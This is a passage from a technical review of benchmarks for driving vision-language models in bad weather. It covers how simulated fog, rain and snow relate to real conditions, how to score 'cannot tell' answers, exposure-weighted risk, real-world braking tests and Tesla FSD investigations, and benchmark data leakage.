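Three recent benchmarks test VLMs in real adverse conditions. *AD2-Bench* (Wei, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs from ACDC, other datasets and the web. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) presents AWDB, a benchmark built from dashcam clips the team collected. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses K-Radar, a set of drives recorded with cameras, LiDAR and radar. All three benchmarks sort scenes by condition but have no ordered severity levels, so none is graded.

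| Benchmark | Conditions | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD2-Bench | rain, snow, fog, sandstorms, night, complex traffic | about 10,000 images, 70,000 questions | expert answers, including more than 5,000 step-by-step chains of reasoning |
| AWDB | with or without snow, with or without a hazardous event | 509 clips | human descriptions, a winter-weather flag, hazardous events |
| ObsDriveBench | normal weather, rain, sleet, snow, fog, by day and night | about 1,300 test frames, 13,000 test questions | answers drafted by models and checked by people |

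The models tested on AD2-Bench, which include general-purpose VLMs, scored below 60 percent. Some of the benchmark's tasks, such as inferring what a partly hidden pedestrian intends to do, would be hard in any weather. Without the same questions on clear images, the score doesn't show how much the weather lowered accuracy. A language model such as GPT-4o also grades each step of a model's reasoning from 1 to 10 against an expert's answer, which shows whether the reasoning first went wrong in describing the scene or in drawing conclusions from it.

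On AWDB, open and proprietary VLMs detected winter weather with 97 to 99 percent accuracy, but accidents with only 51 to 79 percent. If about half of the clips show an accident, the lowest figure is no better than guessing. Using five frames per second instead of one generally improved the responses, especially from open models. AWDB's four categories also allow accident detection to be compared with and without snow, which the overall accuracy hides. If a model misses more accidents in snow, the snow may be making them harder to see, although the difference could also arise because the clips show different accidents.

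ObsDriveBench includes questions that directly test whether VLMs can tell what is observable. It labels each object as fully observable, partly observable or unobservable, separately for camera, LiDAR and radar. For example, a van in fog might be invisible to the camera but clear on radar. The VLMs receive the LiDAR and radar data as overhead images. Other questions cover where objects are, which one is risky, what cautious action to take and whether a planned path is safe. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

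| Model | What can be observed | Spatial questions | Identifying the risk | Cautious action | Judging a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 94.7 | 52.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14.3 | 32.6 | 56.8 | 99.6 | 42.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead warrants some caution because Yan and colleagues also used the model to refine the labels and questions, which Qwen3-VL-32B had helped draft. PhD-level annotators then checked every question against the sensor data, but reviewers may accept a proposed answer that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

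Yan and colleagues conclude that bad weather makes it harder for models to judge what each sensor can observe, and that most do best in normal weather. Their results by condition don't support this well. GPT-5 scored 39.6 percent in normal weather, 48.2 in snow and 53.6 in sleet. Of the ten off-the-shelf models with usable weather scores, seven did best in some kind of bad weather. (Perception-R1's scores are identical to Alpamayo-1.5's, apparently by mistake.)

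This may be another effect of unmatched scenes. In snow, more objects are likely to be partly observable or unobservable, so a model that habitually gives those answers will score higher there without judging visibility any better.

### Do rankings and losses carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It found that robustness to synthetic image changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as those in newly collected photographs. Most of the natural changes did not involve weather.

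Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to driving in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They compared how segmentation models trained on Cityscapes scored on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. They used only severity level 3, so the results can't show whether the shape of a severity curve carries over to real weather.

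| Simulated corruption | Real images | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 |

The strong result for snow is surprising because simulated snow looks quite different from real snow. For fog, simulated frost predicted the real scores better than simulated fog did. As Becker and colleagues note, fog in this family of corruptions is a simplified approximation with fixed settings. A corruption's name is therefore a poor guide to the real condition it represents. The weak result for night is little evidence about simulated darkness, because the brightness corruption makes pictures brighter.

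The main text gives the number of models only as "multiple", and the uncertainty depends heavily on that number. With 20 models, for example, the 95 percent range would be about −0.11 to 0.69 for fog and 0.69 to 0.95 for snow. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports what appears to be the same comparison, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect real images, since synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. This conclusion is too strong, even for segmentation. They correlated scores rather than drops in score, and a generally better model will tend to score higher on both sets even if it is no more robust. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy a model will lose. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in simulated snow, the correlation would still be 1.

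*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open VLMs on driving videos with simulated rain, snow, night and fog, and on 572 videos actually recorded in those conditions. The "graded" in its full name refers to three levels of question difficulty. The weather isn't graded, because each simulated scene has only one corrupted version.

Some rankings reversed. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B in all four simulated conditions but lost to it in all four real ones. These are the simulated results, averaged over the three levels of questions:

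| Accuracy in simulated conditions (%) | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 60.8 | 58.8 | 63.1 | 62.7 |

The reversal may have little to do with weather. Across all 12 types of corruption in the benchmark, including those applied to everyday videos, MiniCPM lost 9.7 points compared with clean videos and Cosmos-Reason2 lost 9.8, so MiniCPM's overall lead already existed on the clean videos, at about 79.1 to 76.9 percent. The real videos come from other datasets and have separately written questions, and Cosmos-Reason2 may be better at those. Testing both models on clear-weather videos from the same real sources would help to show whether this explains the reversal. The 23 models also form 253 pairs, some of which will reverse by chance, though a reversal in all four conditions is less likely to be chance alone.

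An average can also hide how models compare on the questions that matter most. In simulated fog, Cosmos-Reason2 was behind overall but ahead on the easiest questions, 77.1 to 74.1 percent. For the real videos, He and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate each question's relevance to safety from 0 to 100, and the easiest questions averaged 73.0 while the hardest averaged 51.5.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic weather raised its accuracy on videos of real weather from 76.7 to 81.1 percent, or about 75 more correct answers out of 1,716. Some of this gain may come from practice with driving videos and the question format. Fine-tuning on clean versions of the training videos would show how much the synthetic weather contributed.

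ObsDriveBench provides a smaller comparison. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on K-Radar, including its bad-weather scenes, and called the result ObsDrive. They tested both models on two sets of nuScenes scenes: DriveBench, which has simulated conditions, and the DriveLMM-o1 test set, which has real rain and night. The table shows how much ObsDrive's accuracy differed from the original model's when both received only camera images.

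| Condition | Simulated, range over four tasks | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.3 to +1.4 points | −1.6 points |
| Darkness or night | +1.0 to +1.5 points | +0.3 points |

ObsDrive did better than the other model in all 20 DriveBench settings but worse in real rain. These differences are small and published without margins of error, and the two tests used different questions, so the reversal doesn't prove that simulated rain gives misleading results. Adding LiDAR had a larger effect, raising both models' accuracy in the real conditions by 7 to 10 points.

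Gangisetty and colleagues used both real and simulated weather, but they reported accuracy for one and the rate of changed answers for the other, so the two results can't be compared. Their real-weather set is also small, with 16 foggy and 26 rainy images.

A better test would use three pictures of each place: a clear one, a real foggy one and a copy of the clear one with simulated fog at the same measured visibility. Researchers could ask each model about permanent features, such as signs and lane layout, and calculate how much accuracy it loses in each kind of fog. The correlation between these two losses across a few dozen VLMs would measure transfer much more directly than any of the results above. No study seems to have reported this correlation for driving VLMs yet.

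### When is "cannot tell" the right answer?

A benchmark should accept "cannot tell" as an answer to questions about what is visible, such as whether anyone is on a crossing that fog hides completely. It should usually expect a decision on questions about what the car should do, because slowing down may still be right when the crossing can't be seen.

The correct answer also depends on which sensors the model receives. If fog hides a van from the camera but the radar shows it, "cannot tell" is right for a model with only the camera image and wrong for one that also receives the radar data. ObsDriveBench's separate labels for each sensor could support scoring answers this way.

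The designers of a graded benchmark have to decide when a question becomes unanswerable. ACDC's annotators used clear images of the same places to help label areas they couldn't recognize in the adverse image, and marked those areas as uncertain. Designers could instead show each severity level to a new group of people and change the correct answer to "cannot tell" once people do no better than guessing. A good model would start to abstain at about the same level, unless it can use evidence that people miss.

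Simply adding "cannot tell" as a correct answer can reward constant refusal. Suppose a benchmark has 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones.

| Model | Right on answerable | Abstains on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Abstains selectively | 76 | 10 | 70 | 73% |

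The model that always abstains beats the one that always answers, although it is useless. A fairer measure of abstention subtracts the rate of unnecessary refusals from the rate of justified ones:

$$J = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{unanswerable}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{answerable})$$

Both extreme models score 0, and the selective one scores 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. $J$ doesn't measure whether the other answers are right, so a benchmark should report it alongside accuracy on the answerable questions.

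ObsDriveBench's questions about cautious actions show the risk of leaving out the second term. Many models scored above 90 percent on these questions but often failed to identify the danger. If the cautious option is nearly always correct, a model can score this high by always choosing it. Including clear scenes in which the car should keep going would show whether a model does this, which matters because stopping without reason in a busy lane is also dangerous.

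Leaving refusals out of the total creates the same loophole as leaving out invalid paths. Gangisetty and colleagues exclude unclear responses from their accuracy figures. Under that rule, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right scores 80 percent, higher than a model that answers all 100 and gets 75 right.

A benchmark can also discourage guessing with a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - k(1-p)$ points from answering. Answering is worthwhile only if

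$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

A model should always guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but with a penalty of $k = 4$, it should answer only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. The penalty can also depend on the mistake, since reporting that an occupied crossing is empty is worse than reporting that an empty one is occupied.

A model can follow such a rule only if its confidence is informative. In the tests by Mammen and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision-7B had an AUROC of 34 to 41 percent on STRIDE-QA Bench, with both clean and corrupted images. Its uncertainty score tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so abstaining when the score was high would have removed a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

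## What can a score say about deployment safety?

The risk of letting a model drive depends on how often the car meets each driving condition, how often the model makes an error there, and how often such an error causes harm. Let $w_c$ be the share of driving decisions that fall in condition $c$, $e_c$ the chance of an error in that condition, and $h_c$ the chance that an error leads to harm. The risk per decision is then

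$$R = \sum_c w_c\, e_c\, h_c$$

A benchmark can estimate at most the middle term, $e_c$. The exposure $w_c$ depends on where and when the car operates. The chance of harm depends on speed, traffic, the car's other sensors, and whether an emergency brake or a human supervisor catches the error in time.

Even the estimate of $e_c$ holds only for the benchmark's own items. Benchmark builders choose scenes that suit the test, so the error rate on those scenes may differ from the rate on the road in the same fog. The fog is usually simulated, and results on simulated weather only partly carry over to real weather. The items are often questions, and models that answer them better don't reliably plan better paths.

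Most items are also single frames, while a moving car gets many views of the same hazard. Suppose two models each miss 5 percent of pedestrians in a test on separate frames, so they get the same score. On the road, one model misses pedestrians only in scattered frames and detects each of them a fraction of a second later. The other misses the same one pedestrian in 20 in every frame until the car reaches them.

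### Two models in fog

Suppose a car does 90 percent of its driving in clear air, 8 percent in light fog and 2 percent in dense fog. The error rates of the two models below are invented.

| | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Plain average | Weighted by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 90% | 8% | 2% | | |
| Model A, errors | 1% | 3% | 20% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Model B, errors | 2% | 3% | 5% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

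Model B has a much better plain average, but model A makes fewer errors on the road. The plain average gives dense fog a third of the weight, as if a car spent a third of its time in it. If light fog stays at 8 percent of driving, A makes fewer errors until dense fog reaches about 5.8 percent, so operators in a foggy valley and a desert city could rightly choose different models from the same results.

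In the weighted figures, every error still counts as equally harmful. The next table shows harm-weighted errors per 100 decisions, where an error in clear air or light fog counts as 1.

| Assumption | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are equally harmful everywhere | 1.54 | 2.14 |
| Errors in dense fog are 3 times as likely to cause harm | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Errors in dense fog are 10 times as likely to cause harm | 5.14 | 3.04 |
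| The car never drives in dense fog | 1.14 | 2.04 |

Model B is safer if an error in dense fog is more than three times as likely to cause harm. That ratio is plausible because a driver or a backup system has less time to correct a mistake about an obstacle that appears late. But traffic may slow down in fog, which would make collisions less severe. The benchmark scores don't show whether the ratio exceeds three.

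If the car stops operating in dense fog, model A is safer again, since its only serious weakness no longer matters. But stopping has risks, because another driver may hit the stationary car. The car also has to recognize that the fog is dense. If errors in dense fog are ten times as likely to cause harm and the car fails to recognize 10 percent of dense fog, model A's total is 1.14 + 0.40 = 1.54, and B's is 2.04 + 0.10 = 2.14. If the car fails to recognize more than 30 percent, B is safer. The importance of A's poor score in dense fog therefore depends on how well the car recognizes dense fog, which the benchmark didn't test.

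### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a model gets through 250 independent scenarios without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{250}$. The largest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percent. This is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. (For $n$ scenarios, $3/n$ is a good approximation.) RoboDriveBench has 250 scenarios, so a planner with a perfect record on it could still fail in about one of every 83 similar scenarios.

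Human drivers crash far less often than that. In 2023, US drivers had about 6.1 million police-reported crashes over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or one every 530,000 miles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). There were 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles.

If each of the 250 scenarios lasts 20 seconds, as scenes in nuScenes do, and the car drives at 50 km/h, they cover about 43 miles in total. Even if the model never fails in those 43 miles, its true failure rate could still be one every 14 miles. The comparison with crash rates is rough, because benchmark scenes are usually harder than an average mile and most failures wouldn't cause a crash. But the two rates differ by a factor of more than 30,000, and a clean record on ten times as many scenarios would still leave a factor of more than 3,000.

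Road testing has the same problem with rare events. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.26 per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death. If 2 percent of its driving is in dense fog, it would have to drive 12 billion miles in total to cover 240 million in fog.

A small test is much better at disproving a claim than confirming it. Suppose a company claims that its model fails in fewer than 1 percent of scenarios in moderate fog. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of six or more failures in 250 scenarios would be only about 4 percent, so six failures would be good evidence against the claim. No failures in the same 250 scenarios wouldn't confirm it, because the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 1.2 percent.

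### What the benchmarks are good for

The case for graded benchmarks rests largely on this asymmetry. In ExceptionDrive, every planner drove into the hazard region in most scenes, and a great many of the images would have to be flawed for a safe planner to get that result. Researchers can therefore learn that these planners have a problem with unexpected obstacles without testing them on public roads.

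Benchmarks can also guide more expensive tests. When the RoboDriveVLM planner used all its sensors, its path error more than doubled between the middle and hard levels of darkness. A team with a week on a closed track could therefore concentrate on the light levels between those two and spend less time on mild darkness.

Scores can also help catch regressions, which are losses of performance after a software update. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same saved images and compare their results question by question. Suppose the new version gains 2 points overall but loses 8 in simulated heavy rain. Even if the simulation is a poor copy of real rain, the loss is a reason to investigate before releasing the update. A benchmark can serve this purpose without predicting a crash rate, as long as its scores drop when something important breaks.

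Graded results can also help set the limits of the operational design domain. If a model's errors rise steeply once visibility falls below 200 meters, its developer might provisionally restrict the car to visibility above 300 meters and then check that limit in real fog. This works only if the severity levels have physical units.

### Why safety engineers ask for more

Many safety engineers argue that only evidence about the whole system can justify deployment. A car whose model has a 5 percent error rate may still be safe if a radar-based brake catches the mistakes. Brakes that respond late, or an operator who sends the car onto ice, may make it dangerous even if the model makes no errors.

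Component scores also don't show whether failures occur together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of pedestrians. Both fail for one pedestrian in 10,000 if the misses are independent, but for one in 100 if the same circumstances cause all the misses. Separate tests of the camera and the radar can't distinguish these cases.

Two safety standards show where a graded benchmark could fit. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but the software overlooks a pedestrian in fog. In the standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off such a hazard. The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known and unknown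 hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level.

Fog is a known triggering condition, and a graded benchmark can help measure how thick it has to be before a model fails. A fixed list of 15 corruptions helps much less in finding unknown hazards, because somebody had to think of each corruption first. Developers look for unknown hazards through long drives on real roads, varied simulations and reports from cars already in use.

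UL 4600 is a standard for products that operate without human supervision. It asks the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or a passing score. In a safety case for a car that may drive only when visibility is at least 300 meters, a benchmark could support some claims and not others:

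| Claim | What a graded benchmark could contribute | What else the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects pedestrians in time at 300 m visibility | error rates at 600, 300 and 150 m | tests in real fog, on the car's own cameras |
| The car recognizes when visibility falls below 300 m | results on confidence and on "cannot tell" answers | comparison with a visibility meter on the road |
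| The car then stops in a safe place | nothing | closed-course and road tests |
| The list of dangerous conditions is complete enough | very little | road driving and incident reports |

Neither standard is a US law. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, none of which requires a score on an image benchmark. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind the certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will consider, among other things, how much the certification relies on Tesla's decision that certain standards don't apply to the vehicle.

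The European Union requires vehicles to be approved before sale. Under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documentation and test the vehicle. A benchmark result could be part of that documentation, but it can't replace the vehicle tests.

A bad benchmark score can matter to a deployment decision, even though a good one can't justify deployment. If a model fails in conditions where the car is supposed to drive, the developer has to show what else in the car prevents harm.

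### Six cars in a weather hall

In 2026, the German automobile club ADAC tested the automatic emergency brakes of six production cars in artificial bad weather. The results show what a whole-vehicle test can add, although they don't measure how well a VLM would drive.

The tests took place in a hall in Roding, Germany, where engineers can produce rain and fog at several intensities. Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Assistenzsysteme im Regen und Nebel* reports that a lamp also imitated low sun shining through the fog. Each car approached an obstacle at 30 km/h, and its system had to detect the obstacle and brake on its own. The obstacle was either a stationary dummy car with its rear lights on or a pedestrian dummy crossing the test car's path at 5 km/h.

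Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie* gives overall scores of 92 percent for the Mercedes CLA, 88 for the Nio EL6, 78 for the Tesla Model Y, 77 for the Subaru Impreza, 65 for the VW T-Roc and 38 for the BYD Seal. It doesn't give the formula for these scores, so 78 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the Tesla avoided 78 percent of the collisions.

None of the cars passed every scenario. Dense fog was the hardest condition, and most of the cars failed to react reliably to either obstacle in it. The Mercedes, which has radar and a camera, still braked in time. But in light fog with rain, it detected the crossing pedestrian, started to brake and then stopped braking for no apparent reason. (The Hungarian site Vezess instead reports that the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there.) The Mercedes would have passed a benchmark question such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?",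 so its score would not have reflected its failure to keep braking.

The Nio, the only car with LiDAR in addition to radar and a camera, reacted poorly or not at all when visibility was below 20 meters. Interia attributes this to laser light reflecting off the water droplets. More sensors don't guarantee a better result, although they clearly helped the RoboDriveVLM planner in simulated fog. The fog in the hall was much thicker than even the 50-meter fog in the benchmarks. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car going 30 km/h needs about 19 meters to stop, so 20 meters of visibility leaves almost no margin. With an automatic brake that reacts in half a second instead of 1.5 seconds, the car needs about 11 meters.

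The most useful difference between the cars was how they behaved at their limits. The Subaru's system warned of restricted visibility and switched itself off in a controlled way, which ADAC considered exemplary. The Tesla, which uses only cameras, coped with rain and light fog. In harder cases, it detected the obstacle or warned the driver but didn't make an emergency stop. The BYD hardly reacted to obstacles in heavy rain and dense fog, and it didn't warn the driver that its systems were impaired.

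Whole-car tests use the right equipment but include very few trials. ADAC ran each scenario up to three times and stopped after two runs if the results agreed. By the earlier calculation, three successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, and two with a rate of up to 78 percent. The runs therefore show that a car can brake in dense fog, but they don't establish how often it will. A benchmark with thousands of images gives a precise error rate, but it doesn't test the car itself.

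Not all the published accounts are independent either. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* describes much the same setup and results, but it comes from 4activeSystems, the company that supplied the dummies.

A second ADAC test of six cars, published in October 2026, found that emergency brakes had trouble with pedestrians in reflective clothing at night, a weakness that no common list of corruptions would have revealed. ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reports that the brakes reacted late or not at all. ADAC's release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), says the problem affects work clothes and children's clothes. Reflective strips make a pedestrian easier for people to see, so a severity scale based on human judgment would rate a reflective vest as easy, even though these systems failed on it.

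### Waymo's account of its own testing

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a broader approach in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). The company says it validates its system for winter weather by driving on roads, testing on closed courses and running large-scale simulations. On closed courses, it can provoke extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice. Simulation covers rare events, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025.

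Waymo also says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed when it detects poor grip. In the risk formula, slowing down lowers the chance that an error causes harm, even if the model makes just as many errors. The company also sets guidelines for when its cars operate in local conditions, which lowers exposure. A benchmark score based on recorded images would not reflect either precaution.

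These are the company's claims about its own product, and the account gives no crash or error rates for any weather. Waymo reports more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall but only "tens of thousands" of miles in snow. Even 50,000 snowy miles without a crash would be compatible with a true rate of one crash every 17,000 miles. Much of the evidence about snow therefore has to come from simulation and closed-course tests, so it is important to know how closely their results match those on the road, which Waymo's account doesn't report.

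### The investigation of Tesla's system

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, provides a public record of failures in low visibility. FSD is a camera-only driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began to examine whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

In March 2026, NHTSA published its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or particles in the air, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

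This failure would make model A dangerous in the worked example. A weakness in dense fog does little harm if the car recognizes the fog and hands over control in time. Tesla has a degradation detection system for this purpose and started developing an update in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate because NHTSA doesn't state how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility. There may also have been more crashes, since Tesla described gaps in its data that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. The investigation is still strong evidence of how such a system can fail. Benchmark builders could test for similar failures by raising the glare level by level and recording whether a model gives a low-visibility warning before or only after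 it loses track of the vehicle ahead.

The agency has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation that can lead to a recall. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report relaying coverage from the US site Electrek, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July 2026, with answers due by August 12. The subjects included an internal document whose title refers to radar "saving us" and a 2024 change that made the degradation alert yellow instead of red and removed its sound.

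Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the analysis was still open in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It also describes an October 13 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active, or that poor visibility played any part. But if the driver's account is right, the crash shows how much the harm term depends on the supervisor, because the same model error is far more dangerous when nobody is watching the road.

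### When the test leaks into the training data

If a model was trained on a benchmark's answers, its score is a poor estimate of even the middle term of the risk formula. Many driving benchmarks, including DriveBench, reuse public recordings that developers also use to train driving models. Developers train general-purpose VLMs on huge collections of web data, and outsiders usually can't check whether that data includes a benchmark's images or answers.

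In a graded benchmark, leakage can look like robustness, because fog doesn't make a memorized answer harder to remember. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30 percent of the questions and can recall them at every fog level. On the others, its accuracy falls from 60 percent in clear air to 40 percent in fog. The measured scores are

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.72$$

in clear air and

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.58$$

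in fog. The model appears to lose 14 points instead of 20, and to keep 81 percent of its clean score instead of 67 percent. Making new fog with a different random seed wouldn't help, since the street and the answer would be the same.

Testing a model with blank images can detect leakage from memorized question texts, but not answers the model has linked to a particular street, because it needs to see the street to recall them. A better check is to record new scenes after the model's training has ended, write questions by the same procedure and compare the scores. If the model gets 72 percent on the public scenes and 60 percent on the new ones, leakage is a likely explanation, although the new scenes may also be harder.

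A developer can also overfit to a test without training on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 60 percent, tests each on the same 1,000 questions and publishes the best result. If the scores vary independently, chance alone will put that result about 3 points too high.

Corruptions can leak into training too. A model trained on fog from one program may learn to undo that fog and still fail on fog from another. Benchmark builders can test for this by keeping one fog program secret, or by keeping the whole test set private and running models on it themselves. Outsiders can't check a private set for wrong labels, but an independent body with access to the images could do so without publishing them.

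Tests of whole cars face a similar problem, because manufacturers know the standard scenarios in advance and can tune their cars to pass them. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has responded by adding "robustness layers" to its 2026 tests. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues explain in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that these layers introduce controlled variations so that systems have to work as consistently on public roads as on the test track. However, Interia reports that Euro NCAP will rely on manufacturers' data for bad weather instead of running its own tests. ADAC gave this as a reason for putting the six cars in the weather hall.
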